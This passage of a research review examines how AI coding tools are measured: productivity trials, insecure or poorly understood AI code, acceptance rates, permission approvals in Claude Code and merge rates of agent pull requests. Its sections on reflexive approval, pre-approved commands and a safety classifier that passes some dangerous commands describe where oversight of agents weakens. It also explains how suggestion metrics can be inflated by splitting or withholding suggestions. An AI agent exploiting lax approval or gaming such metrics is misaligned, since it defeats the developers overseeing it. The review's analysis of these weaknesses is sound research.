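Google's engineers worked in unfamiliar code, while METR's first group had spent years in theirs. Looking things up is one of the jobs that AI took over in METR's recordings, so it would plausibly save more time for people who have more to look up. The type of task matters too, because a set task has clear instructions and a definite end, while a change to a mature project also has to fit unwritten conventions.

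Counting pull requests and measuring time can also give different results for the same developer. If AI leads her to split one change into two, her count doubles although she has done no more work. Cui and colleagues argue that the usual size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. METR avoided the problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned, but its method can't capture the value of extra tasks that AI makes quick enough to do.

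The tools changed too, but METR's first trial already included an early agent. Its developers used Cursor's agent features on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed, supervising the agent one task at a time. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe all the earlier productivity studies as tests of completion or chat tools. Neither METR trial covers the agents released since, which can take on much larger changes.

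Because the trials differ in all of these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributes. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025, ten of them randomized. They expressed each effect in standard deviations so that they could compare studies with different outcomes. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory settings, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure was clearly above zero. These results are a good reason not to apply a laboratory result to a working team, though three company studies and four open-source ones are too few to show that there is no effect outside the laboratory.

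More recent tools don't guarantee a gain either. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports an industrial comparison from October in which developers using an agent finished 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit on the first of two days. On every task, they took at least as long as the developers without one. But each task had only two developers with the agent and two without, so one unusually slow developer could change the result.

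### What the clock leaves out

Most of these measurements cover the author's side of the work. In its first trial, METR told developers to count only their own active time. If a pull request waited three days for review and then needed 20 minutes of changes, they recorded the 20 minutes but not the wait or the time the reviewer spent reading. If AI saved an author 20 minutes but added 30 minutes to the review, the trial would show a gain.

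The extra pull requests in the company experiments also needed reviewers. In the earlier queue example, a 26% increase would raise arrivals from eight a day to just over ten, slightly more than the team can review. Cui and colleagues counted completed pull requests, so someone at those companies presumably dealt with the additional ones, but we can't tell from the count whether reviewers worked longer or spent less time on each. At Google, the task was complete once the tests passed and didn't need a colleague's approval.

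The first METR trial has the most evidence about checking, and it is mildly reassuring. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and nine minutes when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious drop in the quality of the pull requests. But the developers' reading of every line was self-reported, and people can read a line without noticing what is wrong with it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), for instance, found that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding.

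Measuring only completion time can also make careless use of AI look like faster work. If the developers in METR's first trial had stopped reading and cleaning up AI code, their recorded times would have fallen by up to 9%, before any rework requested by reviewers. Some participants in the second trial told METR that the quality of their finished work and the amount of testing and documentation differed depending on whether they had used AI. Part of any time saved may therefore reflect a change in what developers considered finished.

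## Experiments on what people miss or fail to understand in AI-written code

A developer who finishes sooner with AI may have missed more mistakes or may understand less of the code she submits. To find out, researchers have graded the finished code, asked other developers to extend it, and quizzed the people who produced it.

### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

The best-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), used a tool that is now obsolete. The 47 participants, 85% of them students, had up to two hours for short programming tasks with security pitfalls. Thirty-three of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant running OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 language model that shares its name with the later agent. The other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

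Perry and colleagues graded the answers by hand. On four of the five tasks they analysed, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often. The proportions with and without the assistant were 21% and 43% for encrypting text, 3% and 21% for signing a message, 12% and 29% for restricting access to files, and 36% and 50% for adding a database entry. The fifth task, formatting a number in C, showed no large difference. The comparison group had 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points of its results. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

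People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Within that group, those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the least secure code. On the file task, average trust was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones. One participant received message-signing code that lacked an import statement, added it, wrote tests and submitted the code once the tests passed. The code was insecure, but the tests checked only whether it worked.

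Models have improved so much since then that these failure rates are a poor guide to current tools. But *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison across programming languages, still found more high-risk vulnerabilities in AI-generated code than in human-written code, such as passwords written directly into the program. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether developers would have noticed the flaws or felt as confident as Perry's participants did.

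### Code that someone else has to extend

Correct, secure code can still be hard to change later. Researchers often estimate this difficulty from properties of the code, such as how deeply its conditions are nested. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured it more directly in *Echoes of AI* by giving one developer's code to another and timing the next change.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, producing 39 valid solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new developer one of these solutions to extend without AI. Of the 75 who finished, 40 had started from AI-assisted code and 35 from code written without AI. The time they needed is a fairly direct measure of maintainability, which means how easily other people can change the code.

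The median time was 136 minutes for those extending AI-assisted code and 173 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.56). Test coverage, the share of the code that tests run, was about 70% in both groups. Code quality scores were also nearly identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10. CodeScene, where Borg works, makes the tool that produced those scores.

The null result is compatible with a wide range of effects. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. AI-assisted code therefore probably didn't take these developers twice as long to extend, but it could have taken them 20% longer. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (about two thirds of a standard deviation) and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About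 half of all participants also took breaks, and the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates.

Borg and colleagues did not randomize AI use in the first phase. They assigned the AI condition to developers who already liked working with AI, and this group had fewer advanced Java programmers. Differences in the code could therefore come from the developers as well as from the AI, although the researchers adjusted for skill in part of their analysis.

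The experiment dates from late 2024, and no participant handed the whole job to an autonomous agent. A few came close, and their results show that an average quality score can hide how much code there is to review. Nobody working without AI added more than 660 lines, while one AI user added 10,788. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a styling library, and the user received the second-highest quality score of the first phase. Each file may have been easy to read, but a reviewer would still have had to decide whether to read them all.

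### What developers learn when AI does the work

Unlike Borg's experiment with newcomers to the code, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examines how AI help affects the understanding of the person who receives it. Its participants were 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary of the research, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), describes them as mostly junior.

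The developers had 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the concepts behind the tasks, reading code, and finding errors in it. In the first pilot, 35% of the comparison group used AI despite being told not to, so the researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

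Developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them. The gap was smallest on reading code, the skill closest to ordinary review. But the researchers hadn't planned to compare question types, and each type had only a few questions.

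Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
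| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first and fourth rows are the most interesting pair for code review. Both groups let AI write the code, but the group that then asked questions about it took four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as well. That group had only two people, though, and participants chose their own approach, so the ones who asked questions may have been more curious or better at learning. A trial that told people which approach to use could test whether asking questions improved the scores.

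The result supports one link in the feedback loop that Agarwal and colleagues proposed, from less engagement with code to less understanding of it. It doesn't establish the whole loop, because participants took the quiz right after the task and didn't return months later to review code. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that results in this field vary widely with the tool's design, and that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

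Anthropic expects agents such as its Claude Code to have a larger effect than the chat assistant did. That is plausible, since an agent leaves a developer even less to work out, but the trial didn't include an agent.

### Reviewing code with an AI label

A reviewer who knows that AI wrote a change might read it more suspiciously. To test this, researchers can show the same code to two groups of people and tell only one group that AI wrote it, so that any difference between the groups' reviews comes from the label.

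In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as each reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and rotated which passages had this label across participants.

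Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage and about five seconds (33%) on a six-line passage, but made little difference on the shortest passages. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations didn't change. Khojah and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers were no more thorough, although many said they had been, but eye-jump distance is a rather indirect measure of thoroughness. The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it, some by going back and forth between prompt and code. Some of the extra time may therefore have been spent comparing the two.

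Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran a much larger experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers, who each reviewed four pieces of code. A sentence in the commit message stated whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments.

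The same engineers did rate identical code about 0.15 standard deviations lower when its author was listed as a junior engineer rather than a principal engineer, so they were paying attention to who wrote it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the author's title stayed at the top of the screen, while the sentence about AI was easy to miss.

Earlier experiments had found that reviewers penalized AI use or machine authorship. Butler and colleagues cite one by Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas 98% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code. In a 2020 experiment by Huang, Leach and colleagues, reviewers rejected patches more often when they were labeled as machine-written. Familiarity with AI may explain why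 the Microsoft results differed, but so may the wording, since the Microsoft engineers always saw a human author who had used AI as a tool. Their answers may not apply to a pull request that an agent opened by itself.

Equal treatment is good news for developers who worry about admitting they used AI. It is less reassuring about defects, because it means reviewers don't check AI-written code more carefully where it is riskier.

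### Who finds the planted defects

Both labelling experiments used code with planted bugs, but neither measured how many the reviewers found. Butler and colleagues noticed that some engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, and began requiring at least one. Khojah and colleagues told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. The results therefore show how people treat AI-labelled code, but not how much they miss.

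*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes AI agents that write scientific code and reports a test of the checks on that code, using planted defects and, for comparison, 69 sound changes. Of the 47 defects that reached the AI review stage, each of the eight models tested caught between 31 and 46. Each model also wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes, and the model that caught the most defects made the most false rejections.

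That model would create a lot of work if people had to look into every rejection. If 5 of 100 changes were defective, then at the measured rates it would catch nearly all five but also reject about 55 of the 95 sound ones. Its objections to the sound changes always included inadequate tests, which a team might sometimes find useful to know, but someone would still have to read the objections.

Whether reviewers catch a bug also depends on what they need to know to spot it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers checked five Python functions, each with one planted bug, and detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They did well when something in the code itself looked wrong and badly when spotting the bug took outside knowledge of the subject. For one function that used the wrong interpolation method, all five reviews raised a different concern and declared the code correct.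 Five functions are too few to establish a general rate. A colleague who knows the subject might well catch what these reviewers missed.

AI review comments could also help human reviewers find more bugs. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that nine expert developers used a tool that writes such comments for fifteen days, and four said it saved them time. Developers complained that some comments only explained the code or focused on irrelevant areas. The study recorded developers' opinions of the tool but had no comparison group and didn't count defects, so it can't show whether they caught more bugs.

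### Small tasks with nothing at stake

The files and snippets in these experiments are realistic in size by the standards of Google's older reviews, but small compared with what agents now produce. Khojah and colleagues worry that the extra time reviewers spend on AI-labelled code will grow as the code gets longer and more complex. It might, but reviewers facing 3,000 lines could instead start skimming, and an experiment with a 77-line file can't show which they would do.

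Unlike the developers in METR's first trial, participants were also working with code they had never seen, which makes it harder to notice an edit that breaks an unwritten convention. In their research review *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that AI raises productivity on new code but that the gains shrink or reverse in mature codebases. They found no study designed to test this. Such a study could also count the defects that reviewers miss in each kind of code.

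Participants in these experiments would not have to repair the software if it failed, which may have made them less careful than they are at work. The time pressure was also different. Khojah's reviewers had up to ten minutes for each file and no other pull requests waiting.

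## What suggestion acceptance rates measure

AI vendors, unlike the researchers who ran those experiments, have records from ordinary work. An autocomplete tool can log every suggestion it displays and whether the developer presses a key to take it. From these logs, vendors calculate the suggestion acceptance rate:

suggestion acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown

If a developer accepts 30 of the 100 suggestions a tool shows her, the acceptance rate is 30%. A closing bracket counts as much as a whole function. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at the company accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines, which implies that they rejected longer suggestions more often. The rate leaves out the times when the tool could have made a suggestion but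 didn't, so a vendor can raise it by showing fewer suggestions.

### GitHub's 2022 study

The acceptance rate owes much of its standing to *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), by Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged each person's answers and compared the averages with dozens of usage measures, including how much accepted code was still in the file some minutes later.

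The researchers were surprised to find that acceptance rate correlated more strongly with how productive developers felt than any measure of whether suggestions stayed in the code. But the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in developers' answers. The share of shown suggestions that remained mostly unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of 0.23. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with perceived productivity.

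Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough draft to edit can help more than a perfect but obvious line. That is plausible, though people who already like Copilot may accept more of its suggestions and rate it more highly. METR's first trial also later showed that people can feel productive without being productive.

GitHub promoted the finding in a blog post, GitHub's *Research* (2022), and *Communications of the ACM* republished the study in 2024 as *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended against using the acceptance rate as the only criterion of quality, but by 2024 people were using it for more than the study supported. In August of that year, GitHub (2024) advised customers with custom models to track acceptance rates to see how much the models were improving. The documentation for Antenna, a service that reports on software teams,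 calls the rate "a direct measure of the quality and relevance" of Copilot's suggestions.

### Accepting is not checking

The log records the same keystroke whatever a developer's reason for accepting a suggestion. She may accept it in order to read it, since code is easier to judge in place, where the editor highlights errors. She may want the first three lines and delete the rest, or she may accept it without reading it.

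Tracking later edits provides a little more information than the acceptance rate alone. The average developer in the 2022 study saw 1,872 suggestions in four weeks and accepted 504. Of those, 329 were unchanged after 30 seconds and 241 (48%) after ten minutes. The count rises to 382 (76%) if we include suggestions in which the developer had edited less than about a third of the text.

Survival can reverse a comparison based on acceptance. Suppose two tools make suggestions of similar length during similar work:

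| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 50 |
| Accepted | 30 | 20 |
| Still in the code later | 25 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of accepted suggestions that survive | 83% | 50% |

Tool B has the higher acceptance rate, but Tool A leaves two and a half times as much code in place. A developer might still prefer B, because she has to dismiss only 30 unwanted suggestions instead of 70. And if nobody has read the 25 suggestions kept from Tool A, some of them may be wrong.

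The survival of accepted code is therefore also an ambiguous sign that the developer checked it. Code may stay because she read it and found it correct, or because she never looked at it. Her edits may be the best evidence that she was paying attention.

Commit rates for code written by agents are ambiguous in the same way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit, or 65.4% excluding code that the agents themselves rewrote. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output reached a commit, compared with 55.9% where the developer and agent both contributed.

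Baumann and colleagues say the difference could mean either that the agent's output was better or that users scrutinized it less. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits that agents wrote almost entirely, and 0.15 in those that users and agents wrote together. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the code that survived more often was evidently not safer.

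### What the rate is good for

Vendors can collect acceptance rates quickly and with almost no effort. Cursor's autocomplete handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that they can release a new version and gather the data for the next round of training within two hours. An experiment such as Borg's, by contrast, needs dozens of developers to spend hours taking part.

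The acceptance rate is most useful for comparing two versions of the same tool. If a vendor randomly assigns developers to the old or new version, a large enough difference in acceptance probably comes from the tool. Ziegler and colleagues recommend using the rate to evaluate small changes to a model, but not to compare tools that work very differently.

Comparisons between teams are less reliable because the rate depends on who is coding and when. American users in the 2022 study accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers who had accepted more in the past. DX's *Copilot's impact on productivity* summarizes three company experiments in which developers with longer tenure were 4.3% less likely to accept Copilot's suggestions.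 Hiring many new developers could therefore raise a company's rate without any improvement in the tool.

Once vendors train tools to raise the rate, it becomes harder to interpret. Jackson and colleagues explain Cursor's method with a simplified example in which the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and earns nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

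expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Cursor's model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before. They had fewer bad ones to dismiss, which is an improvement, but the higher rate didn't mean the tool was contributing more code.

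Splitting suggestions can raise the acceptance rate without helping developers. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and developers accept 30. If the tool cuts each suggestion in half and shows the second half only after a developer accepts the first, they could accept 60 out of 130. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, although the accepted code is the same. Ziegler and colleagues warned about this in 2022. GitHub acknowledges in *The road to better completions* that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters developers keep.

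Longer suggestions aren't necessarily better. An early version of GitHub's new training produced overlong completions with too many comments, so the company began penalizing unnecessary comments. Developers can also accept incorrect suggestions of any length, so the insecure message-signing code in Perry's experiment would have counted as a success by this measure.

### From accepting lines to approving actions

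A developer using an agent may decide whether to let it run a command, keep its changes to a file, or use anything from a whole session. Combining these decisions into one rate makes little sense, because a single rejection could remove one line or a day's work. The figure of under 44% from METR's first trial, for example, isn't comparable with an acceptance rate for autocomplete.

Approving a command also involves risks that a developer can't find by reading the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose passwords, without changing the program's code. The risk may not be clear from the approval request either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the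 script contains.

Many developers approve actions before the agent proposes them. They can tell Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, or bypass its permission requests altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission requests bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which is nearly the same as allowing anything.

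Pre-approval distorts the approval rate for the remaining requests. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session and the developer has pre-approved 80 of them. She approves 19 of the other 20, a rate of 95%. The next day she pre-approves ten more routine actions and approves nine of the remaining ten. Her approval rate falls to 90%, which makes her look stricter, although she now sees half as many requests.

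Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't agree to everything. The company suspects that many people approve commands by reflex, but a high approval rate can't establish that, because a careful user would also approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

To test attention more directly, a research vendor replaced one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits fatigue, though testers who reached 50 requests may have been working differently from the start. The test is better evidence about checking than any acceptance rate, because the researchers knew the request should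 be refused. However, the environment was artificial, and testers might have been more careful with their own files.

Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company used these results to justify making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its plans from August 2026. In this mode, the classifier allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones, and the user takes over approvals if it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. The developer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The classifier checks whether an action is harmful, not whether the resulting code calculates the right postage.

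### How approval changes with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study republished by The Greek Courier, found that users approved more in advance as they gained experience. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is one request and the agent's work on it.

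Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each action and intervene when something goes wrong. The study was done before auto mode existed, when manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from people discovering the settings. People who reach 750 sessions may also have wanted more autonomy from the beginning. And a developer who has turned off permission requests can no longer stop an action by refusing one, so she would have to interrupt more often to keep the same control.

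Interruption counts leave out much of what users do to correct an agent. In Baumann's data, Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, with little change over time, but they objected to the agent's work in about 46% of their prompts. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about why they intervened. The most common reason, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. An interruption is therefore some evidence that a person was watching, but not that they were watching for dangerous actions.

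Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. In Wu's survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so they weren't compensating by reviewing the requests they received more closely.

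*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey of 107 practitioners, in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Self-reports like these probably overstate care. But developers who approve commands without reading them may still read the code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 experienced developers at work, and nine carefully reviewed every change their agent made.

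### What vendors report now

By 2026, vendors were publishing measures of use and output alongside or instead of acceptance rates. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. It also says that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, although developers who adopt auto mode may have been more productive already. GitHub counts the pull requests that agents open and the characters that developers keep. Devin's *The Golden Metrics* proposes the percentage of code that AI writes and characters per opportunity, which includes the moments when a tool makes no suggestion.

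These measures fix some of the acceptance rate's problems. For example, characters per opportunity would not rise just because a tool hid its less promising suggestions. But a developer who stopped reading her agent's code could open more pull requests, keep more of its output and let it write a larger share of the program, and all three figures would rise.

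## How many agent pull requests are merged, and why others fail

Anyone can see whether a project merged an agent's public pull request, so researchers outside the AI companies can calculate merge rates themselves. Most of those who have done so used the same dataset.

### The AIDev dataset

Li and colleagues built the first release of AIDev by searching GitHub for traces that five agents leave. It contains 456,535 agent pull requests from 61,453 repositories. Devin opens pull requests from its own bot account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of the branch name, and Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author. AIDev misses a pull request if the developer deletes the co-author line or renames the branch, so it probably undercounts pull requests from agents that people run on their own machines. The first release includes only 1,509 pull requests from Claude Code.

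To look more closely at established projects, the researchers took the 7,122 agent pull requests from repositories with more than 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They compared these with 6,628 pull requests from the same repositories that had no trace of an agent. They call the second group human, though some of its authors presumably used AI too.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) extended the collection to 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August 2025, with a detailed subset of 33,596 from repositories with more than 100 stars. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) later gathered pull requests from AIDev's repositories up to the end of September 2026 and added Google's agent, Jules. AIDev includes only repositories where an agent has worked, as *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) points out, so the rates don't describe GitHub as a whole.

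### Merge rates and waiting times

Most of the table below covers the popular repositories in the first release. The last column gives merge rates for the larger subset, from Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*

| Author | Merged | Rejected | Merged, leaving out open ones | Median time to merge | Median time to reject | Merged, larger subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
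| Human | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% | 3.9 hours | 27.6 hours | n/a |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% | 0.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 82.6% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% | 6.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 59.0% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 65.2% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% | 2.2 hours | 93.9 hours | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% | 17.2 hours | 4.6 hours | 43.0% |

Projects merged pull requests from every agent less often than those from people. The agents' ranking depends on whether pull requests that are still open count as failures. LogicStar, which runs a tracker of agent pull requests, leaves them out because they have neither succeeded nor failed, and this moves Copilot above Devin. Nearly 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open, perhaps because GitHub had introduced the agent only five weeks before the data ended.

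The median time to merge a pull request was 18 minutes for Codex and 17 hours for Copilot. Copilot opens its pull request before writing the code, but it finished half of its jobs within 13 minutes, so its working time explains little of the wait. The medians leave out pull requests that were still open, which makes agents with many of them look faster than they were.

The overall merge rate in the larger subset was 71.5%, but it fell to 51% without Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests.

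### Why the raw rates mislead

Developers discard some of an agent's work before it appears on GitHub, and the amount varies by agent. Copilot opens a draft pull request without anyone's approval, whereas Codex creates a pull request only after a person approves the work, according to LogicStar. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and do 60 well. If the first publishes every attempt and the project merges only the good ones, its merge rate is 60%. If the second agent's users discard 30 of its 40 bad attempts before publication, its merge rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%.

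The developer who opens an agent's pull request may also merge it. Farrag notes that Codex, Claude Code and most Cursor pull requests appear under the developer's own account, while Copilot and Devin use bot accounts. In Farrag's data, 38% of the review comments on Codex pull requests, 43% on Claude Code's and 51% on Cursor's were on work submitted by a project owner, member or collaborator, who may well have permission to merge it. The share was 1% for Copilot and 7% for Devin. Consistent with this, *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's characteristics best predicted whether a Codex pull request was merged, while review and discussion best predicted it for Devin.

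Self-merging also complicates comparisons over time. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a tracker covering mid-2026, lists merge rates of 91.5% for Claude Code, 87.1% for Codex and 80.5% for Copilot, all higher than in AIDev. The agents have improved a great deal since 2025, but Amplifying warns that a high merge rate alongside a low review rate is a sign of self-merging, not of human approval. The two samples also differ. The ranking changes too, with Codex well ahead of Claude Code in AIDev but slightly behind it in Amplifying's data.

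Merge rates also depend on the kind of task. In the larger subset, projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Documentation made up 21% of Codex's work in the first release and 8% of people's, which raises Codex's overall merge rate relative to theirs. Still, projects merged 82% of Codex's bug fixes and 42% of Copilot's, so the mix of tasks can't explain most of the difference between those two agents.

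Whether a pull request is merged also depends partly on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, found that projects merged 37% of fixes from an agent they had never seen before and 70% if they had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests. The study also compared Copilot fixes that were merged or rejected without any comments. The two groups were similar in description length and size of change, but the merged fixes came from projects that merged more of agents' work in general (77% against 45%). Those projects may trust agents more, or they may have learned which tasks to give them.

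### The same developers with and without an agent

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) removed some of these differences by matching 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had written without it in the same 157 projects. They left out any that were still open. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

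That seven-percentage-point gap is a third of the 21-point gap between Claude Code and people in the first AIDev release, with open pull requests excluded from both. So who uses the agent, and where, may account for much of the larger gap. The comparison is rough because AIDev's popular subset had only 101 Claude Code pull requests. Developers also chose which tasks to give Claude Code, and Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 of its pull requests because they couldn't find a match.

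The median time to merge was a little over an hour for both Claude Code pull requests and the others, and projects merged a similar share without further commits (54.9% for Claude Code and 58.5% for the others). But the Claude Code pull requests were larger, with a median of 48 added lines compared with 24, and 40% of a sample of the merged ones served more than one purpose, compared with 12% for the others. Reviewers may have handled the extra code as quickly because Claude Code's descriptions were much longer (a median of 355 words compared with 56), or because they read the code less closely.

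### Why projects turn agents' work down

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected the comments, test results and commits of 717 closed agent pull requests by hand to work out what had happened. Of the 353 rejections, 35.7% were clear agent failures, such as code that failed its tests or that a reviewer reported didn't work. Another 31.2% came from workflow constraints. For example, someone else had already made the change, the pull request had gone stale, or its author had opened it only as a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

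These shares differ between agents, which affects how to interpret their merge rates. In the wider set of 9,799 pull requests that the sample came from, projects merged 71% of Codex's, 59% of Copilot's and 54% of Devin's. But clear failures accounted for 48% of Codex's inspected rejections and only 24% of Devin's. Multiplying each agent's rejection rate by its share of clear failures gives about 14% of all closed pull requests for Codex, 14% for Copilot and 11% for Devin. If every unexplained rejection was also a failure, the figures would be 24%, 29% and 25%. The samples are small, with only 57 rejections for Copilot, and they can't include work that Codex users discarded in private. Even so, visibly broken code doesn't seem to explain most of the large differences in merge rates.

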